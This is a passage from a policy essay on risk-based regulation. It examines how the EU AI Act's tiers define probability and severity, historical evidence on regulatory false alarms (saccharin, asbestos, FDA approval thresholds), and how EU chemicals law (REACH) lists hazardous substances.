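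Smaller steps weaken the incentive. If the duties rose in four steps of €250,000 and the shortlist crossed only one of them, the company would build it. But this adds three more boundaries, each with disputed cases and paperwork for the regulator. The AI Act softens its step differently, by scaling the requirements inside the high-risk tier to a system's intended purpose and risks. A vendor of a modest tool can therefore argue for lighter documentation, though it still has to produce some.

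### What "probability", "severity" and "combination" could mean

Even with better boundaries, measuring where a product lies would still be a problem. Gasiola and colleagues show that the key terms in the Act's definition of risk, "probability", "severity" and "combination", each have several reasonable meanings, so the same system can fall into different tiers depending on which meanings are used.

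The Act doesn't specify the event whose probability is to be assessed. The paper compares this with a weather forecast of a 40% chance of rain, which might mean that it rains on 40% of such days, or that rain will fall for 40% of the day, in which case some rain is nearly certain. Suppose a chatbot causes a harm once in a million conversations and holds ten million conversations a year. The expected number of harms is ten, and if the conversations are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000,000, or about 99.995%. The provider could truthfully report a probability of one in a million per conversation while a regulator reported near certainty over the year, so the same chatbot could belong in either the bottom or the top row of a risk matrix.

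The contradiction disappears if the assessor multiplies the harm per conversation by the number of conversations. An assessor who looks only at the harm per conversation will overlook small harms that accumulate. Gasiola and colleagues give the example of social media posts, each of which may affect a user's mental health only slightly. But a provider can manipulate a yearly total by splitting the chatbot into ten products with a million conversations each. Each product's expected number of harms then falls to one, and its chance of causing any harm falls to 63%, while the public still faces the same ten expected harms.

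Estimates also depend on how much data the provider collects. If it reviews 100,000 conversations, it will find no harm about nine times in ten. A statistician who relies only on observed frequencies would then estimate the probability of harm at zero, while one who takes the upper end of a 95% confidence interval would estimate it at about 3 in 100,000, or up to 300 harms a year. The paper points out that a provider allowed to use the first method has a reason to collect little data. This form of "risk hacking" is easier than altering the product, because the provider only has to choose a convenient definition or a small sample. For events that have never happened, such as an AI system helping someone build a biological weapon, there are no frequencies to observe, so the estimate depends on the assessor's prior belief.

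Severity is even harder to measure. Someone whose personal data leaks may suffer no visible loss, people value the same property differently, and the effects of one decision can spread to people whom nobody traces. There is also no agreed unit. The Commission concluded in its 2021 impact assessment that it could not express effects on fundamental rights in money. Courts sometimes do so anyway. In one case, an EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully transferred abroad. Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking harms instead of pricing them. Each time a court decides that data protection outweighs a company's freedom to do business, it ranks one above the other, and many such decisions could support a coarse scale from low to very high. A ranking can show which of two harms is worse, but not whether ten small harms outweigh one grave one, which is the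 comparison needed for the chatbot.

Regulators must also choose how to combine probability and severity. Expected risk multiplies them and adds up the results over all possible harms. A severity-first method first discards every system whose worst harm is below some threshold, then considers the probability of harm from the rest. Suppose a shopping tool misleads half its users at a cost of €200 each, and a benefits tool wrongly cuts off one claimant in a thousand, a harm that lawmakers value at €10,000. Expected risk is €100 per user for the shopping tool and €10 per claimant for the benefits tool, so a threshold of €50 would regulate only the shopping tool. A severity-first regulator with a €1,000 threshold would discard the shopping tool and might well regulate the benefits tool. A probability-first method could sort systems differently again.

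The paper argues that the Act puts the severity of a harm before its probability. Article 5 bans the police from using live facial recognition in public places, with narrow exceptions, however rarely it goes wrong. A calculation of expected risk would allow a practice that could cause grave harm if the harm were improbable enough. Probability matters later, for instance when a provider uses the exemption filter. This reading explains the bans well but Annex III less well, because the employment entry also covers the targeting of job advertisements, where each missed advertisement is a small harm and the worry is about thousands of them.

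In this account, the tier depends on both severity and a two-step balancing test. The first step considers a system's purpose, which explains why the ban on emotion recognition at work exempts medical and safety uses even though the intrusion is the same. The second step weighs the burden of regulation, and the legislature then chooses the lowest tier that brings the balanced risk down to an acceptable level. The test uses nearly the same inputs as the expected-value cut-offs. The main difference is the acceptable level, which can justify controls that cost more than the harm they avert. Neither the Act nor the Commission has set that level, so the test describes how lawmakers might have reasoned but doesn't predict which tier they will choose for the next product.

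### The charge that the Act isn't risk-based

Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, supports tiers based on risk but argues that the Act doesn't really have them, and so over-regulates some areas and under-regulates others. (The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body for technology companies, supported the paper.)

Ebers first objects that the Act considers harms without weighing benefits. EU law on medical devices lets a manufacturer justify a risk by showing that the benefits outweigh it. A neural network that nobody can fully explain might therefore be acceptable in a diagnostic device if it is much more accurate than a transparent alternative. The AI Act also applies to that device, but Ebers finds it unclear whether the Act lets accuracy excuse opacity. This conflicts with the balancing test, but Gasiola and colleagues describe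 a balance that the legislature struck when it drew the tiers, while Ebers wants one for each product. The Act does require the Commission to consider the size and likelihood of benefits before it adds a use to Annex III, but only as one factor in a list. Ebers would make benefit a separate criterion.

Ebers also argues that the tiers rest on little evidence. The Commission relied heavily on a public consultation with closed questions and suggested answers, while conceding that robust evidence of harm from AI was scarce. Parliament and the Council then added bans and high-risk areas with little or no justification. He concludes that the tiers are a political compromise and "largely arbitrary". This is a serious criticism of the process, but scarce evidence doesn't show that the tiers are wrong. Weak evidence can be reason enough to regulate where missing a hazard would do far more harm than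 a false alarm. The better criticism is that the legislature never published a comparison of those harms.

The third complaint is that a closed list replaces the assessment of individual products. A tool that finds duplicate records can fall under Annex III just because of the sector that uses it, and its provider must then document why it deserves an exemption. A robot that chats with elderly people in care, or an app that advises on diet and exercise, falls outside the high-risk tier if it doesn't count as a medical device, even though it may affect its users' health. He also cites military AI and self-driving cars as dangerous uses that the Act leaves out, but these examples are weaker because other EU rules govern car safety and defence is largely a matter for the member states.

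Ebers wants regulators to weigh risks against benefits, but he also holds that fundamental rights are non-negotiable minimums that an act either violates or doesn't, and that a scale of risk is therefore the wrong way to protect them. If that is right, a risk-benefit test can't decide the tier of a hiring tool, whose main hazard is discrimination. He can resolve this tension by leaving rights to other laws and applying tiers only to safety, but that would mean removing most of Annex III.

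### The case for fixed categories

A company deciding whether to spend three years on a product wants to know its duties at the start. A list can provide that, while an assessment of the finished product comes after the company has spent the money. Lists also treat competitors equally. Two vendors selling nearly identical ranking tools have the same duties under Annex III, whereas under individual assessment the vendor with better lawyers and statisticians would tend to get the lower tier. Individual assessment would therefore benefit large companies most, which weakens the claim that it spares small firms.

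Categories are also easier to enforce. An inspector can establish from a brochure that a program ranks job applicants, but needs the provider's data to challenge its estimate of one harm in a million. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, adds that the large unregulated tier saves enforcement resources as well as sparing harmless products. He defends the Act's structure as a mix of precaution, which supports the bans, and proportionality, which supports lighter duties for lesser risks. He compares it with a principle from industrial safety that requires companies to reduce a risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. If "grossly" means three times, a company must pay for a €1 million control if it averts at least about €333,000 in expected harm. This is stricter than weighing the two sides equally, and it defines "acceptable"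 risk more precisely than the Act does.

Some uses may also be wrong however well they work. If a government may not score its citizens' general conduct, a ban on social scoring isn't over-inclusive when it stops a harmless example, because the ban protects a limit on what governments may do to people. This argument is strong for the bans in Article 5 and much weaker for the high-risk tier, where the Act allows systems that may discriminate and only requires providers to reduce the danger. Even the bans have exceptions, such as live facial recognition to search for missing persons, so the legislature did trade off rights in some cases. Gasiola and colleagues reconcile the two positions by protecting only the core of a right from trade-offs.

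Lists and individual assessment can also work together, with the list creating a presumption that a company may rebut. The exemption filter already does this, so the Act is less rigid than Ebers suggests. The filter's weakness is that the provider judges its own rebuttal and can choose which definition of probability to use. Requiring a regulator to approve each exemption before sale would remove that conflict of interest, but it would bring back the cost of assessing each case, which a list avoids. Gasiola and colleagues propose the cheaper remedy of requiring estimates under several interpretations of probability. The chatbot's provider would then have to report ten expected harms a year alongside its one-in-a-million estimate.

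## Looking back: how often regulators raised false alarms or missed hazards

When a company and a regulator can't agree on how likely a harm is, past decisions offer some guidance. Regulators have restricted chemicals, foods and medicines for more than a century, and researchers have checked which restrictions were unnecessary and which came too late. Others have estimated the cost of each kind of mistake. Most of this work concerns health and the environment, where scientists can often eventually establish whether a substance was dangerous.

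### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Critics of health and environmental rules often say that regulators overreact to scares. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, collected 88 cases that other writers had presented as overreactions and checked them against later scientific reviews. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a regulator had taken measures against a suspected risk and later evidence gave "high confidence", meaning a probability of at least 67%, that the risk did not exist. Four cases qualified. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter from 2013, list the verdict on every case, which gives these totals:

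| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| No regulator acted on the alarm | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only some of the hazards | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

One of the four false alarms was a 1977 US requirement to label saccharin as a cancer risk, after the sweetener had caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later concluded that the way it caused cancer in rats appears to be irrelevant in humans. Another was the reluctance of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve food irradiation, which kills bacteria. The FDA withdrew its approval for canned bacon in 1968 because animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring, and it approved no new uses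 until the 1980s. The other two were a 1976 campaign to vaccinate all Americans against swine flu and a 1971 decision to plant extra corn in case a crop disease returned. Only the saccharin and irradiation cases resemble placing a product in too high a risk tier.

Preparing for a hazard can be a reasonable decision even if the hazard never arrives. In 1976, doctors found that sick soldiers at a US army base had a flu strain resembling the one that killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918–19, and President Ford asked Congress for $135 million for vaccines. The pandemic never came, and a rare nerve disease turned out to be more common among vaccinated people. But the 1968 flu pandemic had cost the country $3.9 billion. Leaving side effects aside, if vaccination could avert half of such a loss, the programme was worth its budget as long as the probability of a pandemic was above about 7%. One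 adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until a clearer signal appeared, which would have kept the choice open in the way Arrow and Fisher recommend. The head of the disease control agency thought distribution would then take too long.

In a reply titled *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) criticizes the low count of false alarms, arguing that the study labelled many uncertain risks as real. For example, it treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values, and it took assumptions about how much contaminated soil children swallow as evidence that a dioxin risk was real. Criteria like these could cause the study to miss false alarms.

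The unsettled cases affect the false-alarm rate even more. Scientists can rarely prove that something is harmless, and Hansen and Tickner note that the World Health Organization's cancer agency had put only one substance in its "probably not carcinogenic" category. If we leave out the unsettled cases and the alarms that no regulator acted on, 4 of the remaining 45 were false, or about 9%. If all 32 unsettled hazards proved harmless, and regulators had acted on every one, the total would be 36 of 88, or 41%. The study is good evidence that critics exaggerate how common false alarms are, though it is weak evidence that they are rare.

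Hansen and colleagues asked only whether a hazard existed, which is a narrower question than the one tiers raise. Regulators can still respond to a real hazard with too strict a rule. Nitrites, for example, prevent botulism in cured meat but can form carcinogens in the body. A ban would have removed the danger from carcinogens but increased the danger of botulism. In 1978, US regulators avoided both over- and under-protection by choosing a middle tier. They required bacon makers to use less nitrite and to add vitamin C or a similar compound, which blocks the formation of the carcinogens. Within a year of the start of monitoring, nearly all bacon was free of measurable amounts of them.

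Hansen and Tickner suggest that false alarms may be few because agencies already try hard to avoid them. Rule-making is slow, courts review it, and industry challenges it. If so, the low count is a poor guide to how many false alarms a more precautionary regulator would raise.

### A century of warnings about asbestos

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) covers 14 missed hazards, including radiation and the gases that damaged the ozone layer, and examines whether governments could have acted sooner. Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos* covers one of these cases, mainly in Britain.

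| Year | Warning or action |
|---|---|
| 1898 | Factory inspector Lucy Deane reports that asbestos dust injures workers' lungs |
| 1906 | A French inspector reports about 50 deaths among asbestos textile workers; a British inquiry decides not to list asbestos as a cause of industrial disease |
| 1917 | British factory officials find, for the second time, too little evidence for further action |
| 1918 | Insurers in the US and Canada refuse to cover asbestos workers |
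| 1930 | An official study finds asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in 66% of workers with at least 20 years' service |
| 1931 | Britain requires dust controls in manufacturing |
| 1955 | A study finds ten times the expected lung cancer risk among long-serving workers |
| 1960 | Researchers link asbestos to mesothelioma, a usually fatal cancer that can follow a few months' exposure |
| 1969 | Britain tightens the controls but still ignores cancer |
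| 1998–99 | Britain and the EU ban all asbestos |

Asbestos diseases take 10 to 40 years to appear. By the time a study had found harm, factories were usually less dusty, so officials could say the danger was past, and nobody could prove them wrong for another 20 years. Healthy survivors also made the work look safer than it was. When Gee visited asbestos plants as a union safety adviser in the 1980s, workers told him about the retired colleagues who came to the annual pensioners' party, a group that excluded those who had died.

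Britain regulated asbestos in 1931, but the rules covered only parts of manufacturing and left out the people who installed the material, who faced greater danger. A US study of insulation workers with at least 20 years of exposure found asbestosis in 339 of 392. Enforcement was also weak, with only two prosecutions between 1931 and 1968.

The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993, although most experts had accepted its link with mesothelioma by 1965. A study for Greenpeace estimated that a ban in 1965 would have spared 34,000 of an expected 52,600 victims, or about 1,200 for each year of delay. It would also have saved 41 billion of an expected 67 billion guilders in building and compensation costs. These figures leave out the benefits of asbestos, such as fire protection and better brakes, but Gee and Greenberg point out that substitutes for most uses were available by the 1970s.

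### The price of a wrong drug approval

Drug regulation allows a more exact calculation because trials have a stated standard of proof. The usual threshold is 2.5%, meaning a drug that doesn't work should have at most a 2.5% chance of passing the trial. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) worked out which threshold would do the least harm for each of 25 leading causes of death in the US. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) published a journal version under the same title.

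The 2015 paper scores harm per patient from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). Approving a useless drug exposes patients to side effects, scored at 0.07 for every disease. Rejecting a useful drug leaves patients with the disease under current treatment, a harm scored at 0.71 for pancreatic cancer but only 0.05 for prostate cancer. The model assumes an even chance that a new drug works. It also counts harm to volunteers who take a useless drug and to all patients who wait during a trial of a useful one. It finds the trial size and approval threshold with the lowest expected harm.

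| Disease | Harm per patient of rejecting a useful drug | Best threshold | Patients per trial group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% | 1,633 |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.8% | 2,087 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

The FDA's usual threshold is too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases and too lax for the other five. But those five, which include diabetes and breast cancer, account for about three quarters of the cases. If the FDA relaxed its threshold for every disease, it would therefore increase the error for most patients, even though it would reduce it for most diseases.

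Suppose companies test 100 drugs for pancreatic cancer, half of which work, in trials of the best size. At the 2.5% threshold, the regulator approves about 40 of the 50 useful drugs and one useless drug. At 27.9%, it approves 49 useful drugs and 14 useless ones. Raising the threshold is worthwhile because rejecting a useful drug does ten times as much harm per patient as approving a useless one.

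These numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. If only one candidate drug in ten worked, the best threshold for a trial of the same size would fall from 27.9% to below 9%. The model also leaves out the money that patients spend on useless drugs and assumes that approval is final. But the best threshold depends mainly on the severity of the disease, so the finding that one threshold can't suit all diseases is more reliable than any of the percentages.

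### What an imperfect test is worth

Regulators can also make fewer mistakes by paying for more evidence, but tests produce false alarms too. Laboratories have long tested whether chemicals cause cancer by exposing rats and mice to near-toxic doses. Gold, Manley and Ames reported in 1992 that a chemical that causes cancer in one rodent species also does so in a second about 75% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. These tests probably predict cancer in humans less accurately, because humans live much longer and are exposed to much lower doses.

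Manuppello and Willett (2008), in *Longer Rodent Bioassay Fails to Address 2-Year Bioassay's Flaws*, counted 259 positive results in more than 500 tests by a US government programme. The programme later classed only 89 of those substances as known or probable human carcinogens. Both authors work for the animal rights group PETA. Some of the other 170 substances may be dangerous even though there is too little data on people to show it.

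Suppose that 10% of chemicals cause cancer in people, and that a rodent test flags 75% of these and 25% of the harmless ones. Of 1,000 chemicals, it flags 75 carcinogens and 225 harmless ones, so a positive result raises the probability of harm from 10% to only 25%. Suppose also that restricting a chemical costs €10 million and prevents €50 million of harm if it is a carcinogen. By the cut-off rule from decision theory, the regulator should restrict a chemical when the probability is above 20%. Without the test, it would restrict nothing and the average loss would be €5 million per chemical. Restricting only the flagged chemicals reduces the average loss to €4.25 million, so the test is worth up to €0.75 million per chemical. If the harm were €30 million, the cut-off would be 33%, and the test would be worth nothing because even a positive result would not justify a restriction.

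*A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty* (Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues, 2022) cites a classic calculation of this kind, which found that lifetime rodent tests are not cost-effective for most chemicals. The paper's own model adds the cost of delay and compares two hypothetical tests of a chemical that reaches the whole US population. One costs $5,000 and gives a rough answer within a year, and the other costs $5 million and gives a much more precise answer after five years.

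In one scenario, the chemical may be fatal, little is known about it, and the regulator acts only on clear evidence that the risk exceeds a fixed limit. If both results were available immediately, the precise test would be worth $36.7 billion and the rough one $31.4 billion. When the harm done while waiting for results is included, the precise test is worth $23.1 billion and the rough one $28.9 billion. The rough test gives a clear answer for only about 6% of chemicals, compared with 19% for the precise test, but it identifies the high-risk ones, which account for most of the benefit. If the regulator knows more about the chemical at the start, the precise test is worth more even after the delay.

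### What the counts leave out

None of these studies can show how often regulators make mistakes. Most of the 88 alleged false alarms came from four works by writers who were looking for overreaction. The European Environment Agency chose hazards on which governments had acted late. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are few compared with missed hazards, but comparing the two collections can't establish this because neither is a representative sample of regulators' decisions.

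An effective rule also makes it harder to see the harm it prevents. A 1996 US government assessment of acid rain found that most forests showed no known damage, but it also found damage in sensitive mountain forests and warned that more might follow if pollution didn't fall. Critics listed acid rain as a false alarm. If controls reduce the pollution and the damage never spreads, the warning looks exaggerated.

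The counts also leave out the lost benefits of products that never reached the market. Researchers could include food irradiation only because the technique already existed.

In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman tried to estimate what patients lost because of a 1962 US law that required companies to prove that new drugs were effective. He used the pattern of earlier years to estimate how many drugs would have appeared without the law, and concluded that patients lost more from the missing drugs than they gained from avoiding useless ones. Critics replied that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, so the law may have caused only part of the decline. Peltzman also inferred the value of drugs from what people bought, which is a doubtful measure because the law was meant to protect people who couldn't tell a useful drug from a useless one.

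### Which findings apply to AI

The drug results apply best to AI, because they depend on how the harm from wrongly approving a product compares with the harm from wrongly blocking it, not on anything specific to medicine. A single standard of proof for all AI uses would be too strict for some and too lax for others. Patients would die if a regulator wrongly blocked an AI tool that detects a cancer doctors can't otherwise find early, whereas recruiters could read CVs themselves if it wrongly blocked a tool that ranks job applicants. The regulator should therefore accept weaker evidence for the cancer tool. Hansen and Tickner make a similar point about food irradiation, where the false alarm did little damage because better hygiene could also make food safer. The percentages from the drug results can't be reused for AI, since there is no agreed scale for comparing discrimination with a missed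 diagnosis.

The figure of four false alarms in 88 doesn't apply to AI either. Saccharin stayed the same while scientists spent decades studying it, but an AI product may change several times a year. Researchers will rarely reach high confidence that a particular version was harmless, so by Hansen and colleagues' definition, almost no AI rule would count as a false alarm. Legislators can't take the low count as evidence that strict AI tiers have little downside.

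The asbestos case is a closer match for harms that build up slowly, such as the effects of AI companions on teenagers. Frequent updates could create the same false reassurance as cleaner factories did, because by the time a study finds that a product did harm, its provider can say that version is no longer on sale. But a provider can withdraw software in a day, while asbestos stays in buildings for decades, so late action on AI does less harm unless people have come to depend on the product.

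Quick tests are also more valuable for AI than for chemicals because developers update AI products often. By the end of a five-year study of a hiring tool, the version studied would no longer be in use. A regulator could require a cheap bias check for every hiring tool and save expensive field studies for borderline cases.

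## Case history: how the EU lists hazardous chemicals under REACH

REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals), the EU's main chemicals law, is one of the largest working examples of adaptive designation. Since 2007, officials have added chemicals to its lists under criteria in the law, without needing a new law each time.

### From registration to restriction

A company that makes or imports more than one tonne of a chemical a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) and supply data on its properties. ECHA has three weeks to check that the file is complete. *The Need for Speed* (Santos, Buonsante et al., 2022) explains that the law doesn't let the agency judge the quality of the data at this point. If every field contains something, ECHA must issue a registration number, and the company can start selling. ECHA and national authorities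 evaluate some chemicals later and can demand more tests.

A national government, or ECHA at the European Commission's request, can propose that a chemical is a "substance of very high concern". ChemRadar's *EU REACH Candidate List of Substances of Very High Concern (SVHC)* reproduces the criteria. A chemical qualifies if it causes cancer, genetic mutations or reproductive harm, or if it breaks down very slowly and builds up in living things. Other chemicals, such as those that disrupt hormones, can qualify case by case if they cause equivalent concern. These criteria all concern the chemical's own properties, so the proposer doesn't have to show how many people are exposed to it or what society would lose without it. If a committee of member states agrees unanimously, ECHA puts the chemical on the candidate list. If not, the Commission decides.

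Putting a chemical on the candidate list does not ban it. According to an ECHA notice reproduced by the inspection company V-Trust, a supplier whose product contains more than 0.1% of a listed chemical by weight must tell customers how to use the product safely. Consumers also have a right to ask whether a product contains a listed chemical.

ECHA then considers exposure. At least every two years, it recommends chemicals for the authorisation list, giving priority to those produced in large volumes or used widely. The Commission decides which to add and sets a sunset date for each, after which nobody may use the chemical without a permit for that use. A company can get a permit by showing that it controls the risk adequately, or that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists.

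Restriction is a separate route, and a chemical doesn't have to be on the candidate list first. It bans or limits named uses. The Norwegian Environment Agency's *Oktokrilen* (2026) gives the test as unacceptable risk to health or the environment. One ECHA committee assesses the risk and another weighs costs and benefits. The Commission then drafts a rule, national experts vote on it, and the European Parliament and the Council can object. The Norwegian agency's example is octocrylene, a sunscreen ingredient that is very toxic to aquatic life. France proposed limits on its use in cosmetics in July 2025, and by November 2026 the Commission had received the committees' supporting opinions. Most restrictions leave some uses legal. Of the 71 substances under restriction in 2022, only four, including asbestos, were banned completely.

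| Step | What decides | Number | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Whether the file is complete | 23,416 substances (end of 2021) | Three weeks |
| Candidate list | Hazard alone | 253 entries (February 2026) | 6 months from the announced proposal |
| Authorisation list | Hazard, then volume and spread of use | 59 substances (June 2022) | 1 year 11 months from ECHA's recommendation |
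| Permit for one use | Control of risk, benefits, alternatives | 199 decisions (2022) | 9 years 3 months from the proposal for the candidate list |
| Restriction | Risk weighed against costs | 71 substances (July 2022) | 5 years 7 months from the announced proposal |

The times and the 2021–22 counts come from Santos and colleagues. The candidate list's current size comes from Manufacturing Chemist's *ECHA adds two hazardous chemicals to list of substances* (2026), which notes that some entries cover whole groups of chemicals. The list held 224 entries in June 2022 and has since grown by about eight a year, half its earlier pace. In 2001, the Commission estimated that about 1,400 chemicals would qualify.

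### Years of delay

By law, a restriction should take about 30 months: a year to prepare the proposal, a year for the committees, three months for the Commission to draft the rule and three months for Parliament and the Council to object. In practice, the median was 67 months.

Santos and colleagues, who wrote their study for the European Environmental Bureau, a network of environmental groups, also estimate that it takes 19 years and three months to get from registration to restriction. They assume five years for checking the company's data and seven for evaluating the chemical, but concede that these steps partly overlap. A firmer figure is seven years and three months, counted from when officials begin to consider which kind of control a chemical needs.

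Much of the delay comes after the scientists have finished. In 2022, the Commission published a roadmap of 22 restrictions on especially harmful chemicals. *Restrictions Roadblock report* (Hermann, Duguy and colleagues, 2026), a study by the same network and the legal charity ClientEarth, found that six were in force four years later and 14 had stalled. The Commission had never met its three-month deadline for a draft, and its delays ranged from 13 to 47 months. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found that the Commission also took 14.5 months on average to draft permit decisions that were due in three. Companies went on using the chemicals in the meantime, and the Ombudsman called this maladministration.

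Hermann and colleagues calculate that delays to six of the restrictions caused 98,355 tonnes of pollution, about 86% of it lead from hunting and fishing. They assume that a prompt rule would have stopped all the pollution at once, although restrictions usually allow time to adapt. The total is therefore better read as an upper estimate for one politically difficult case than as a measure of the whole system.

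The Commission describes its record more favourably. According to the EU Chemicals Platform's *European Commission unveils revised REACH restrictions roadmap* (2026), it has adopted 11 restrictions since 2022, and six more are in the final stages. Hermann and colleagues leave out restrictions that were already well advanced when the roadmap appeared, which probably explains much of the difference.

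### Incomplete registration data

REACH was meant to make companies prove that their chemicals are safe to use, under the slogan "no data, no market". But because ECHA can't reject a file for poor data, officials who later suspect a hazard often must first request the missing studies. Santos and colleagues report that 93% of the files ECHA checked had unreliable hazard data, and that companies never updated 64% of registrations made between 2008 and 2017. The 93% figure somewhat overstates the problem, because ECHA chooses to check files that are likely to have gaps. Companies still have a clear incentive to leave gaps, since reporting a hazard invites regulation, while a company that leaves a gap stays on the market for years as officials ask questions.

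ECHA also sees the data as a bottleneck. The Food Packaging Forum, a Swiss foundation, quotes the agency's view that officials must confirm hazards before they can control them, and that companies should update their files without waiting to be asked.

Some companies do not register their substances. The Council of the European Union's *REACH Regulation* (2026), a background note for ministers, cites 2,603 inspections in 29 countries. Inspectors found that a third of the substances in mixtures from outside the EU were unregistered, although the law requires registration. Of the restricted substances they checked, 16% did not comply with the rules.

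### Bisphenol A and its relatives

Bisphenol A (BPA) is used to make hard, clear plastic and the resin that lines food cans. Chemists learned in the 1930s that it acts like the hormone oestrogen and considered it as a drug, until a stronger compound, DES, took its place. Doctors later linked DES to cancers in the daughters of women who had taken it. BPA became one of the world's best-selling chemicals, and Europe uses up to a million tonnes a year.

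European officials began assessing BPA in 2003. In 2016, the Commission limited its use in the coated paper of till receipts from 2020, mainly to protect the unborn children of cashiers. Many paper makers switched to bisphenol S, a close relative. In 2023, ECHA put bisphenol S on the candidate list as well, because it too harms reproduction and disrupts hormones. Replacing a restricted chemical with a similar one that turns out to be just as harmful is called regrettable substitution.

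BPA joined the candidate list in 2017. PlasticsEurope, the plastics industry's trade body, challenged the listing in court, arguing among other things that it should exempt BPA that factories use up in making plastic. The dispute was about whether exposure should affect listing. The EU courts ruled against PlasticsEurope because a listing depends on a chemical's intrinsic properties, not on how people use it.

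ECHA recommended BPA for the authorisation list in 2019. The Commission held off because Germany was preparing a restriction on BPA and related bisphenols together, which would have prevented a switch to bisphenol S. In April 2026, Hermann and colleagues reported that Germany's work had stalled and that the Commission hadn't started a planned companion rule on human health. Meanwhile, ECHA has kept listing related bisphenols one at a time. Bisphenol AF joined the candidate list in February 2026, according to *PRIO has been updated with information about new substances* (2026), a notice from the Swedish Chemicals Agency (Kemi). The strongest action on BPA came under a different law, when the Commission banned it from most food packaging in December 2024.

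Both approaches had drawbacks in this case. Listing one chemical at a time left companies free to use related chemicals, while the promise of a rule for the whole family gave the Commission a reason to postpone action on BPA. Hermann and colleagues found the same effect with a flame retardant. ECHA no longer recommends authorisation for chemicals in part of the roadmap, so if the group restriction for one of them is never adopted, that chemical will be subject to neither authorisation nor restriction.

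### Regulating by family

The argument for regulating a whole family of chemicals is that a chemical's relatives are evidence of whether it is dangerous. In the earlier rodent-test example, the regulator should restrict a chemical only if it had more than a 20% chance of being dangerous, so it left untested chemicals alone. But if half of the close relatives of a proven hazard are also dangerous, the regulator should restrict an untested relative immediately. Half of those restrictions will be false alarms, but they are worth accepting because a dangerous chemical does five times as much harm as a restriction.

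PFAS, chemicals that repel water and grease and break down extremely slowly, are the largest test of this approach. The European Court of Auditors' *Der Ansatz der EU im Bereich PFAS ("Ewigkeitschemikalien")* (2026) puts the number of PFAS at about 10,000, of which more than 1,400 are in use. The EU was among the first to act against harmful ones, but many remain unregulated. Santos and colleagues counted 27 restrictions in 13 years. At that rate, restricting the PFAS now in use one by one would take the EU more than 600 years.

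Five European countries therefore proposed restricting nearly the whole family, defined by chemical structure, with temporary exemptions for uses that lack substitutes. The debate is now about which uses society can't yet do without, rather than whether each molecule is dangerous. According to Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction*, the formal process began in July 2021, and ECHA's socio-economic committee adopted its final opinion on 19 November 2026. The scientific stage alone has taken almost as long as the whole process takes for the median restriction. Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026), an AFP report, says the committee supports the restriction and that legislation is expected in early 2027. National experts must then vote on it, so the restriction is not yet binding at the end of 2026.

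The EU regulates smaller families of chemicals faster. Under a separate EU law on persistent pollutants, the Commission has listed a group of PFAS with chains of nine to 21 carbon atoms, according to Générations Futures' *PFAS : les PFCA à chaîne longue (C9 à C21)* (2026). It did so by delegated act, which is also how it would add a use to the AI Act's high-risk list. But chemicals in the shorter half of that range had already spent more than 11 years in the REACH restriction process, the longest case in Santos and colleagues' data.

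Large groups of chemicals are also harder to agree on. Officials have attributed the delay to a restriction on phthalates, a group of plastic softeners, to the difficulty of grouping chemicals around two different hazards. The 2026 roadmap replaced a broad entry on PVC and its additives with narrower groups. *Updated REACH Restrictions Roadmap brings Regulatory Clarity for PVC in Europe* (Szombathy, 2026) presents this change as a gain in clarity. Legislators who control drugs by class must also decide how broad to make each group.

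### Chromium and the limits of case-by-case permits

Chromium(VI) compounds, which factories use for tasks such as metal plating, cause cancer. Two of them show how much the steps of REACH vary in speed. Dichromic acid joined the candidate list in three months, while sodium dichromate took 13 years and six months to reach a permit decision. These are the fastest and slowest times on record for those steps.

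Permits let officials consider each use separately, but each application needs its own analysis. By 2022, ECHA had delivered 352 opinions on permits and the Commission had decided only 199. A company that applied in time can usually keep using the chemical while it waits, so a long queue in effect gives these companies temporary permission.

In 2023, the Commission asked ECHA to prepare a restriction on chromium(VI) instead. *ECHA publishes opinion on chromium(VI) restriction proposal* (Szombathy, 2026) republishes the agency's account of the result. The restriction would limit workers' exposure and factories' emissions across the EU. The risk committee found too little evidence of a safe dose and wanted stricter conditions than ECHA had proposed. The socio-economic committee judged the stricter of two options the best balance and thought anything tougher would probably be disproportionate.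 The Commission has not yet decided.

Kaplow's reasoning about rules and standards supports the change. Many factories use the same compounds in similar ways, so writing one rule takes less work than making hundreds of separate judgements. A common limit will be too strict for some factories and too lax for others, but it at least takes effect on a known date.

### The abandoned revision and two readings of the record

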